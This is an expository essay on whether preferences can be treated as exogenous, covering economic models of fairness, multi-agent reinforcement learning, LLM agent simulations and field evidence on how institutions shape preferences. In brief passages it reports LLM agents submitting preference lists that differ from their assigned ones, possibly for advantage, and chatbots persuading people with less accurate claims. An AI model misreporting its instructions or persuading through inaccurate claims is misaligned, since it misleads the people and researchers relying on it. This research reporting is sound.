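*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) objects to this family of models partly for that reason. Small shifts in the order of the payoffs can change the results dramatically, and a modeller who has to summarise a complicated real situation in a few numbers usually has little basis for choosing them. The objection seems right about many applied models, but it is weaker in a laboratory, where a researcher can measure $b$ in one task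 and use it in another. Someone who gives away a dollar when she is ahead must have a $b$ of at least 0.5, so the model is wrong about her if she doesn't also cooperate with anyone she expects to cooperate.

The envy parameter also predicts behavior in other games, such as the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a share $s$ of a fixed sum and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer. But in experiments, most offers are between 40% and 50%, almost none are below 20%, and responders often reject low ones. Under the utility function above, a responder accepts an offer below one half only if $s - a(1-2s)\ge 0$, which means $s\ge a/(1+2a)$. With $a=1$ she refuses anything below a third, and with $a=4$ anything below 44%.

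Fair-minded people can behave selfishly when the rules change. Fehr and Schmidt show that under certain conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if they care a lot about equality. Therefore, if people behave differently under two institutions, that is not enough to show that the institutions gave them different preferences.

Their model also needs a reference point, the outcome that people regard as fair. For strangers in a laboratory who have drawn their roles at random, they assume this is an equal split among the participants. They acknowledge that reference points arise from complicated processes of social comparison, but they do not model those processes. The model can explain the effects of a concern for fairness, but not why people compare themselves with these particular others.

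### What if Ana doesn't know Ben's preferences?

So far Ana has known how guilty Ben would feel. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi showed how to model players who lack such knowledge. Each player has a type, which fixes her payoffs and her beliefs about the others. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution that everyone knows, called the common prior, and each player learns only her own type.

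Suppose each player is fair-minded, with $a=b=0.6$, with probability $\mu$ and selfish otherwise. Selfish players always defect. A fair-minded Ana who expects other fair-minded people to cooperate gets $3\mu-3(1-\mu)$ from cooperating and $2\mu+(1-\mu)$ from defecting, so she cooperates if $\mu$ is above 0.8 and defects if it is below. If $\mu$ is 0.9, cooperating gives her 2.4 and defecting 1.9. If $\mu$ is 0.7, cooperating gives her 1.2 and defecting 1.7, so cooperation between fair-minded people breaks down even though each of them would like it.

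When players are uncertain about each other's preferences, the model also takes as given how common each type of player is. If Ana sees Ben cooperate, her estimate of the probability that he is fair-minded rises from 0.9 to 1, and she may treat him differently next time. Only her information has changed, since chance settled Ben's type before either of them moved.

### Fines, gifts and the next encounter

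A government that wants more cooperation can try to change people's payoffs or their preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben are selfish, and a court fines every defector 2.50 dollars. Defecting on a cooperator now pays 2.50 instead of 5, and mutual defection pays −1.50. Cooperation is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, whereas in the earlier version it remained one however much guilt the players felt.

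Gifts can have the same effect. Suppose Ana and Ben each make a binding promise to pay the other 2.50 dollars if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each has 3. If only one cooperates, both end up with 2.50, which is less than the defector would get by cooperating (3) and more than the cooperator would get by defecting (1), so both will cooperate. Neither the fine nor the gift changes how they rank sums of money.

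A more selective fine is harder to distinguish from a change of preference. If the court fines only people who defect on a cooperator, a fine of 2 dollars gives a selfish player the same utilities as a player with $b=0.4$ and $a=0$. Nobody could tell the two players apart by their behaviour until the court abolished the fine. The selfish player would then go back to defecting, but someone who had come to dislike exploiting people would not. This is a version of Bowles's test, which looks for behaviour that persists in a different situation.

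Selfish people can also cooperate because they expect to meet again. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect forever after. Cooperating is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor, and defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if $\delta \ge 0.5$. *Why social preferences matter* sharply distinguishes such cooperation from reciprocity, in which people respond to friendly or hostile acts even when they expect no material gain. A single meeting between anonymous strangers would tell the two apart, because a purely selfish player would have no future gain to protect.

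Models of social norms often treat punishment like a court's fine, as something that turns an unstable outcome such as mutual cooperation into an equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues note that the modeller must then also specify how much a sanction lowers its target's payoff. This is easy for a fine, but for a frown or gossip it means making another assumption about the target's preferences.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

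People often care about what others meant or expected. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, players want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them, and they judge an action by the intention behind it. Ana's payoff depends on what she thinks Ben was trying to do as well as on what he did. Such models need psychological game theory, which lets payoffs depend directly on beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter but explicitly left them out because the theory is much harder to apply. Rabin's model covered only two-player games, so it could not handle markets or larger groups.

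In a simplified example, Ana dislikes letting Ben down, and loses $g$ units of utility for every dollar by which he falls short of what he expected. Ben is going to cooperate, and she thinks he believes she will cooperate with probability $q$ and so expects $3q$ dollars. If she defects, he gets nothing and her utility is $5-3gq$. If she cooperates, her utility is 3. With $g=1$, she cooperates when $q$ is at least 2/3. She therefore cooperates if Ben sounded confident that she would ($q=0.9$), because defecting would give her a utility of only 2.3, but defects if he sounded doubtful ($q=0.5$), because that gives her 3.5.

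Her ranking of the same two sums of money has changed because of something Ben said, so in that limited sense it is endogenous. But $g$ and the rule that turns expectations into guilt are still fixed, as in the model of Ana's coffee habit, where past consumption has the role that a belief has here.

### Voting rules and matching markets

Social choice theory starts from a profile, which consists of one preference ranking for each person. Arrow's problem was to turn such a profile into a ranking for society. Mechanism design starts from a desired result, such as an efficient allocation, and looks for rules that will produce it when people pursue their own interests. People may lie about their rankings as a strategy, but theorists still judge the result by people's true preferences.

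A well-known example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962. Each job seeker applies to her favourite firm. Each firm provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until the rejections stop. If everyone reports truthfully, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and firm would both prefer each other to their current matches.

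Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer firm X to firm Y, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. The mechanism matches Ben with X and Ana with Y, which is stable. After a year, Ben's experience at X may have led him to prefer Y, and Y's manager may have come to prefer him to Ana. If so, Ben and Y would both gain by leaving their current matches for each other. The mechanism guarantees stability for the rankings it received, but not after the jobs themselves have changed those rankings.

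McCain uses an Education Game to show how making preferences part of the outcome can affect the idea of stability. One skilled person, A, can teach two unskilled people, B and C. If A teaches and both study, all three become richer, but A's lead shrinks. While poor, all three prefer the richer state. Once they are secure, A cares more about status and would prefer to be poorer but further ahead.

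If people judge by the preferences they have now, neither state is stable. The three agree to get richer, A then withdraws the teaching, and the cycle starts again. If they judge a move by the preferences they would have afterwards, both states are stable. When poor, A refuses to teach because he foresees regretting it, and when rich, he does not go back because he foresees regretting that too. Even here, McCain's model makes a person's current ranking endogenous only by specifying in advance a fixed rule for which preferences go with which state.

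### Several learners in a Markov game

Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 as "stochastic games", and Michael Littman proposed them as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function, $r^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$, which does not change during play. Each agent looks for a policy that maximises its own discounted reward.

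To an agent that ignores the others' learning, its rewards will nevertheless seem to drift. If the other agents follow policies $\pi^{-i}$, the average reward from action $a^i$ is

$$\bar r^i(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,r^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings Ana $1+4x$ on average when Ben cooperates with probability $x$. If Ben learns to cooperate 10% of the time instead of 90%, her average reward from defecting falls from 4.6 to 1.4. Her reward function is the same as before, and it is Ben's policy that has moved. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and it can look very much like a change of reward in the data of a single agent.

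In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues added Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse preferences to reinforcement-learning agents. Five agents played two games in which short-term self-interest hurts the group in the long run. In both games, they moved around a grid collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1.

- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a separate field. Somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, although everyone benefits.
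- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. Everyone has to hold back.

Agents could also fine one another, at a cost of 1 to the agent imposing the fine and 50 to its target.

The original utility function compares final payoffs, but in these games agents eat their apples at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent $j$ a running total that fades,

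$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t,$$

and applied envy and guilt to the differences between these totals. The discount factor $\gamma$ and a further number $\lambda$ together determine how quickly old apples stop counting. They tried a range of values and got their strongest results with an envy parameter of 5 and a guilt parameter of 0.05. The second figure looks tiny beside the 0.4 needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent pays for its lead at every step until the lead fades. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, for example, an apple would add 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on to the running total, 10 in all. A lead of one apple over everyone else would then cost 0.5 altogether.

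Ordinary selfish learners failed to find good outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt did much better, and two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped a lot, even when just one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines.

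They also delayed the envy and guilt signals, and the benefits disappeared. This is good evidence that these preferences worked partly by giving agents an immediate penalty for behaviour whose harm came much later. A selfish agent might eventually learn that overharvesting ruins the orchard, but only by connecting an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later.

The experiments show that some fixed social preferences make cooperation easier to learn, but not how agents would acquire those preferences, because the researchers chose the form of the utility function, searched for parameter values that worked, and decided how many agents would have the preferences. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the mix of agents was an extra setting to tune, and that other agents could easily exploit those averse to earning more than others. They left open whether evolution could produce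 inequity aversion in learning agents.

Leibo and colleagues cite McKee et al. (2020) and Hughes et al. (2025) for later examples of agents that maximise something other than their own material reward. But two members of the 2018 team, Joel Leibo and Raphael Koster, also co-wrote the 2026 theory, which treats the need to supply rewards from outside as a weakness and tries to explain behaviour through predictive pattern completion instead.

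### Preferences written into a prompt

Researchers now often build multi-agent simulations out of large language models. They can describe each agent's preferences in the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts, instead of training the agent on a numerical reward. A written description is much more flexible than a payoff table, but the preferences still usually come from the researcher.

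*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) is the clearest case of taking preferences as given. In its experiment, five agents on one side of a market had to find partners among five on the other. Each agent had a preference list that all the others knew. In some markets the agents negotiated in conversation for up to 30 rounds, and in others the proposing agents submitted rankings to a mechanism. The experiment used two language models, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials of each combination.

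In every combination, at least 86% of the matches were stable under deferred acceptance, compared with at most 60% when the experimenters paired agents at random to negotiate. The language models reported their assigned preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects do in comparable tests. An earlier experiment found that only 45% to 55% of people reported truthfully under deferred acceptance.

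These results support using a mechanism when the aim is to satisfy known rankings, but they don't account for the way negotiation can change those rankings. If a firm persuades a job seeker that she would enjoy working there more than she had thought, the experiment still judges her match by the list in her original prompt, so successful persuasion could count as a failure of the market.

A prompt is also a weaker guarantee than a payoff table, because a language model may not follow it. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable match when the agents submit their assigned lists, so whenever a match was unstable, at least one agent had submitted a different list. We can't tell from the match alone whether that agent was trying to gain an advantage, made a mistake, or had some other inclination from its training.

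Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, wanted to avoid giving agents complete rankings in advance. They simulated a Chinese marriage market in which agents met a few candidates at a time, scored each one, and learned from experience who was likely to accept a proposal. With 50 men and 50 women, average "mutual welfare" was 56.01, compared with 54.87 for Gale and Shapley's method, but unlike that method, theirs did not guarantee stable matches.

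The agents discovered their rankings gradually, but the standards behind those rankings were fixed. The researchers wrote separate preference prompts for men and women, based on regressions from a study of Chinese mate choice. Agent $i$'s score for candidate $j$, $U_i(j)$, has no time index. The minimum that a new partner has to beat does have one, because it depends on whom the agent is with at the time. The researchers also tested the agents by checking how closely their rankings matched the regression results. This test makes sense if the goal is to reproduce measured preferences, but an agent whose taste changed after bad dates would have done worse on it.

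Other simulations let relationships develop while keeping tastes for goods fixed. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 18 agents in a simulated village for 30 rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. The agents produced three goods, and the modellers gave them a Leontief utility function, in which the scarcest good limits utility. In its simplest form, three units of grain, three of cloth and one of wood provide no more utility than one of each. The modellers also specified how the village would share its output.

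Within those rules, the agents specialised in particular kinds of work, and some gained authority because others adopted their proposals. When the agents had similar skills, 34.2% of proposals were within families and 6.9% were between the two families, although there are more possible pairs between the families (36) than within them (30). The agents also revised their moral judgements of one another and how close they felt to them. Some of these changes would count as changes in preferences on Bowles's broad definition, which includes moral commitments. The utility function for goods, however, was the same in the last round as in the first.

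In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) assigned no goals to their 50 agents. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself, and could post publicly, send private messages, join groups or do nothing. The researchers ran the world ten times from the same starting point. Each time, the agents first talked widely and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as one would expect from how sociable each agent was.

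Similar personalities did little to predict which agents would pair up. The emotions they expressed in their first two hours of contact were a better predictor. Pairs whose emotions were both strong and well aligned became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate of 4.2%. Nobody had told the agents to look for such partners, so their choices came partly from events in the simulation, but also from their personas and what the language model had learned in training.

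The researchers then swapped memories between agents with different personas. In twenty swaps, the recipients' answers to personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they received the donor's persona instead. An agent's experiences therefore affected its behaviour as much as its initial persona did. All the swaps used the same strongly authoritarian agent, so less extreme agents might give different results. The repeated pairings also exceeded chance in only one combination of model and personas.

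Behaviour and personality scores are not a preference ranking, and what happened can be described in at least two ways. Experience may have changed the agents' preferences, or the language model and the persona may have stayed fixed and responded to a longer memory, which is another case of state augmentation.

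## Do institutions and experience change what people prefer?

Institutions and experience seem to change some preferences, especially people's views about fairness, helping others and the role of the state. The evidence is uneven, though, because a change in behaviour usually has more than one possible explanation. This was also true of the simulated agents whose memories researchers swapped, but the explanations are harder to separate in people.

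### Three reasons to behave differently

As Ana's switch from coffee to tea showed, new behaviour can come from a new constraint, a new belief or a new preference.

If $B$ summarises her options, $\mu$ her beliefs and $\theta$ her preferences, we can write her choice as $c(B,\mu,\theta)$. A small change in an institution $I$ then changes her choice by

$$\frac{dc}{dI}=\frac{\partial c}{\partial B}\frac{dB}{dI}+\frac{\partial c}{\partial \mu}\frac{d\mu}{dI}+\frac{\partial c}{\partial \theta}\frac{d\theta}{dI}.$$

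If preferences $\theta$ are exogenous, they do not change with institutions $I$, so $d\theta/dI=0$. A study is evidence against this only if it can separate a change in preferences from changes in constraints and beliefs. Bowles's test, which checks whether the new behaviour also appears in a different situation, controls for constraints but not for beliefs.

Bowles argues that markets and other economic institutions do change $\theta$, and he describes five ways in which they might:

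- They frame choices. Someone who receives a service as a citizen may feel entitled to it, while someone who buys the same service compares its price with other things.
- They reward people from outside, which can affect how much people want to do something for its own sake.
- They influence who meets whom and how often, and so which norms pay off.
- They give people tasks, and the tasks affect their values.
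- They alter child-rearing and schooling, through which people acquire many of their values.

He cites a striking 1965 study in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people work on various tasks for less than four hours and then measured their attitudes. The tasks had changed people's opinions on apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. But changes produced that quickly might not last. Leon Festinger's example has a different weakness. A worker promoted to foreman soon adopts the other foremen's opinions, but he may also have learned something about running a factory.

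Bowles admits that the evidence for most of the five effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. On framing, he says he knows of no evidence that people keep making the same choices once the market frame is gone.

### Sharing with strangers

If markets shape preferences, people who live with very different economic institutions should behave differently when they face the same choice. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), tested this in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, mainly using the ultimatum game with a sum worth a day or two's wages. University students in industrial societies offer about 44% of the sum on average. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and refusal rates varied just as much.

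| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Offers alone don't show how generous people are, because even a selfish proposer may offer more to avoid a refusal. Suppose she has 10 dollars to divide and believes that people refuse 2 dollars half the time but never refuse 4. Offering 2 earns her 4 dollars on average, and offering 4 earns her 6, so she offers 4. If she moved to a place where she knew everyone accepted 2 dollars, she would offer 2, even though her preferences had not changed.

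Two findings suggest that fear of refusal does not fully explain the offers. In almost every group where Henrich and colleagues could estimate the most profitable offer, people offered more than that, usually a lot more. In three societies, the researchers also ran a dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. The most common gift was 10% among the Hadza and 50% among the Orma of Kenya. The Tsimané gave 32% on average, and all of them gave something, whereas the most common choice among students is to give nothing.

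Henrich and colleagues then ranked the societies by how much people gain from cooperating in production and how much they rely on markets. Together, these two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average ultimatum offers. The Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, made the highest offers, and the Machiguenga, whose families work almost entirely on their own, made the lowest. Age, sex and relative wealth explained nothing further. However, the 68% comes from a small number of societies whose economies were not randomly assigned. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already share readily with strangers may find it easier to trade with them.

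The players may also not have thought they were playing the same game. In one experiment, players pay into a common pool. The Orma called it a *harambee* game, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau often refused offers of more than half. In their societies, a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver, who decides when to collect. In an article on Evonomics, Henrich says that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. If so, a Machiguenga man who offers a stranger 15% may be very generous to his family.

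How strongly these results count against exogenous preferences therefore depends on how we define a preference. Bowles's definition includes how a person interprets a situation, so under it the experiments are strong evidence against them. If a preference is only a ranking of outcomes, some of the differences between groups may instead come from different beliefs about what kind of situation the participants are in.

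Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found the opposite effect. In his laboratory experiment, anonymity and market competition both made participants less concerned about others. Competition also gave them an incentive to act opportunistically, but that was separate from the change in their concern for others. Both results can be right, because a society with a long history of trade may develop norms for treating strangers fairly even if an hour of anonymous bidding makes people more selfish. Carpenter's experiment doesn't show how long the selfishness lasts.

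### Forty-five years under another system

The division of Germany was closer to an experiment on a whole society. The Allies divided the country for reasons unrelated to its inhabitants' views on welfare, and after 1990 both parts lived under the same laws. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used an annual survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who they thought should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The sample has about 11,400 interviews with West Germans and 7,000 with East Germans.

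In 1997, people who had lived in East Germany before reunification were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to say "only the state" or "mostly the state" than similar West Germans. The gap was widest among those who had spent the most years under communism. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points for people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

East Germans were also poorer, and poorer people gain more from state support whatever their values. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln therefore controlled for household income and, in a further test, for how likely each household was to receive government payments. The gap hardly changed, so personal financial interest doesn't seem to explain it.

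Beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between East and West Germans in support for state help. East Germans were more likely to agree that social conditions determine what people can achieve, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln treat this as one reason for the gap. Two people can care equally about the unemployed and still disagree about state help if one blames the economy and the other blames laziness. Some of communism's effect may therefore have been on people's beliefs about why others are poor.

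The survey questions also did not attach a cost to state support. In a later choice experiment that did, East Germans wanted more redistribution than West Germans but were not willing to pay more tax for it. Communism had not made East Germans more generous in general, either. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln cite experiments by Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann in which East Germans showed less solidarity with anonymous strangers than West Germans.

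The most serious objection is that the two populations may have differed from the start. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that many social and economic statistics already differed across the future border before the Second World War. They also note that a fifth of the East's population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and that those who left were not a random sample. If people who distrusted the state were more likely to leave, the East would have ended up with more support for state welfare even if communism had not changed anyone's preferences.

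Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's best evidence against the migration explanation is that the gap between East and West Germans shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. About two thirds of this came from individuals who changed their views, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. Migration before 1961 can't explain why the same person gave a different answer five years later. Even if migration caused the entire original gap, that change would still be evidence that views respond to living under a new system. But people may have changed their answers because they had seen how private insurance works, which would again be a change in belief rather than preference.

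Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated from the changes up to 2002 that the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but it shrank more slowly after that. When people were asked the same questions again in 2017, the gap was only 4.4 to 11.5 points smaller than in 1997, and individuals' views had on average not converged significantly since 2002. Young people born after reunification to parents from the East were also more in favour of state provision than those with parents from the West. They had never lived under communism, so this looks like Bowles's fifth channel, in which values pass through upbringing.

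### Assigning the experience at random

Experimenters can avoid the problem of who chose to leave by assigning an experience at random. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) gave each child in a randomly chosen group of primary-school children in Germany a mentor, usually a student, who spent time with the child regularly for a year. They then measured how willing the children were to share, how much they trusted others, and how considerately they behaved in everyday life according to their mothers. The mentored children scored significantly higher than the control group, and the difference remained two years after the mentoring ended.

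The children who got mentors were chosen at random, and the mentoring had ended long before the last measurements, so neither selection nor a temporary incentive explains the results well. Because trust is partly a belief about how other people will behave, the results for sharing are better evidence of changed preferences, though children might also share more because they have learned what adults approve of. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of experience on preferences, and its subjects were children of about eight.

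Putting a price on a behaviour may change adults' attitudes to it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

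Removing the fine restored the old constraint, so the constraint can't explain the new behaviour. Perhaps parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy, instead of as an imposition on a teacher who wanted to go home. This would be the kind of lasting frame that Bowles had found no evidence for two years earlier. But parents also learned from the fine that the worst penalty for being late was quite small. Before, they might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Gneezy and Rustichini considered both explanations, and counts of late parents can't distinguish between them. The study also ended only four weeks after the fine was removed.

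In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec kept constraints fixed and, as far as possible, information too. They showed 55 business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then gave the most she would pay. Students with high numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than students with low numbers. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

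Almost all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler device, and more for the better of two wines. The random number affected how much they would pay but not how they ranked similar goods.

Later experiments suggest that the original effect was unusually large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used the same procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. An arbitrary number can probably influence what people will pay for unfamiliar things, but it is unlikely to double what they will pay for a keyboard.

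These students' preferences may not have changed, since they may not have had a price in mind until someone asked. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that people often lack a complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is reasonable. She distinguishes this from plain mistakes, such as preferring a treatment that cures 80% of patients to one that fails to cure 20%. If she is right, the anchoring experiments are mainly evidence that preferences are incomplete, and only indirect evidence that they are not exogenous. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research that fits this well. It shows that people often come to value an option more after picking it, but mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

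### Measuring the same people twice

Economists who think preferences are stable can point to studies that measure people's attitudes to risk or delay and then measure them again months or years later. These results need careful reading, because every measurement contains some noise. If the noise is unrelated between the two occasions, and the test is equally reliable each time, then

$$\text{observed correlation}=\text{reliability}\times\text{correlation of the true preferences},$$

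where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.6, people whose preferences never change at all will produce a correlation of only 0.6. A test with a reliability of 0.75 gives the same 0.6 if the true preferences correlate at 0.8. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence that anybody has changed.

Looking only at the correlation can also hide a real change in preferences. If everyone became equally more cautious after a financial crisis, the correlation would stay the same because it depends only on how people compare with one another, so a researcher has to look at the average as well.

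In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger had about 1,400 people over two years choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, for real money. The overall pattern of choices was the same in both years, and individuals' choices were fairly consistent by the standards of such research. Some people's choices changed, but changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose. This suggests that the changes came from noise or unmeasured influences more than from experience.

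Whether people's risk preferences appear stable depends heavily on how researchers measure them. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave more than 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and repeated them with some of the group six months later. Answers to questions such as how willing people are to take risks in general were quite stable, but behaviour in gambling tasks was much less so. Because the same people completed both, at least some of the instability probably comes from the tasks rather than from changes in people's attitudes to risk.

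All of this is consistent with the evidence from Germany, where a typical gap of about 16 points in support for state provision shrank by only a few points over five years. A test based on interviews with the same people six months apart would have had little chance of detecting such a slow change.

### Feeds and chatbots

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems shape what people attend to, value and come to want. In their opening example, a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. But the recommendations may have introduced her to a band that suited the taste she already had, giving her new information without changing her preferences. Their paper is a theoretical argument and contains no measurements of its own.

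In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to either a chronological feed or one chosen by the company's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They did not significantly change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side.

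Switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable shift in the other direction. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Their feeds therefore stayed different even when the algorithm no longer chose the posts, and the information they continued to receive could sustain new opinions without any change in underlying values. The experiment measured opinions and behaviour. Of the things it measured, policy priorities are the closest to preferences, while views about a criminal investigation are mostly beliefs.

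Chatbots can also change opinions, apparently by similar means. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models, and measured how much they agreed with a statement before and after. The most persuasive models generally made the most factual claims, and their claims tended to be less accurate. This suggests that much of the effect came from changing people's beliefs, but agreement with a political statement depends on both beliefs and values, and the experiment couldn't fully separate them.

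### How long do preferences hold still?

People's patience looks stable enough, at least on average, to treat as given over a year or two, and their general willingness to take risks looks stable enough over several months. Views about the role of the state change slowly, so a researcher can ignore the change when studying next year's tax reform, but not when studying how a pension system works over a generation. Children's preferences may not be stable enough to treat as given even for a year if someone is trying to influence them during that time.

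The type of good matters too. Bronk and Beckert argue that markets help to construct most preferences, but not those for very basic necessities. The anchoring experiments also suggest that a few minutes in a laboratory may shift how much people will pay for something unfamiliar, while their preference between two similar items seems much steadier.

The legal scholar Brett McDonnell, quoted by Hill, thinks the assumption of exogenous preferences may be "not too far wrong" for many traditional economic problems, but he is more doubtful about using it in law, because laws can change social norms. Economists can probably take customers' tastes as given when they model next month's coffee sales, but the day-care centres in Haifa could not safely assume that 12 weeks of fines would leave parents' attitudes to lateness unchanged.

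## Can a model produce preferences instead of assuming them?

A model can produce preferences, but only from something else it takes as given. To predict how 12 weeks of fines would change parents' attitudes to lateness, an economist would need a rule for how attitudes form, and that rule would have its own fixed assumptions. Researchers have tried to derive preferences from a designer's objective, from reproductive success, from parents' wishes for their children and, most recently, from a large body of text.

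### Searching for a reward function

In a two-level model, an outer process selects the preferences that agents in an inner process then act on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built such a model for reinforcement learning. Learning algorithms work in the same way wherever their rewards come from, which makes them very general but leaves open why an agent should have one reward function and not another. Singh and his co-authors start from a fitness function $F$, which gives a score to an agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is then

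$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

To evaluate a candidate reward function $r$, a researcher draws an environment $E$ from the distribution $P$, lets the agent $A$ learn there for a lifetime with $r$ as its reward, and scores the resulting history $h$. She repeats this many times and averages the scores. The optimal reward function is the candidate in $\mathcal{R}$ with the highest average.

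The designer's own objective is the best reward for an agent that would pursue it perfectly, but real agents have limits, and a different reward can work better for them. In the earlier two-state problem, staying in A gives a reward of 1, while investing gives 0 now and 3 on the next move. A designer who wants the highest total over a long life wants the agent to invest, because investing averages 1.5 a move, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 will stay in A. If she adds a reward of 0.5 each time it invests, investing becomes worth $(0.5+0.4\times 3)/(1-0.4^2)\approx 2.02$ to the agent, against 1.67 for staying, so it invests.

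The agent now likes investing for its own sake, although the designer cares only about what investing leads to. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would have invested without the extra reward, so the optimal reward depends on the agent's limitations as well as on the task. The optimal reward also isn't unique, since any extra reward above 0.2 would have worked. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally for choosing an agent's internal goals separately from the designer's.

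In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised its fitness by 1. Drinking did nothing for its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The positions of the food and water varied from one life to the next. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

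| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

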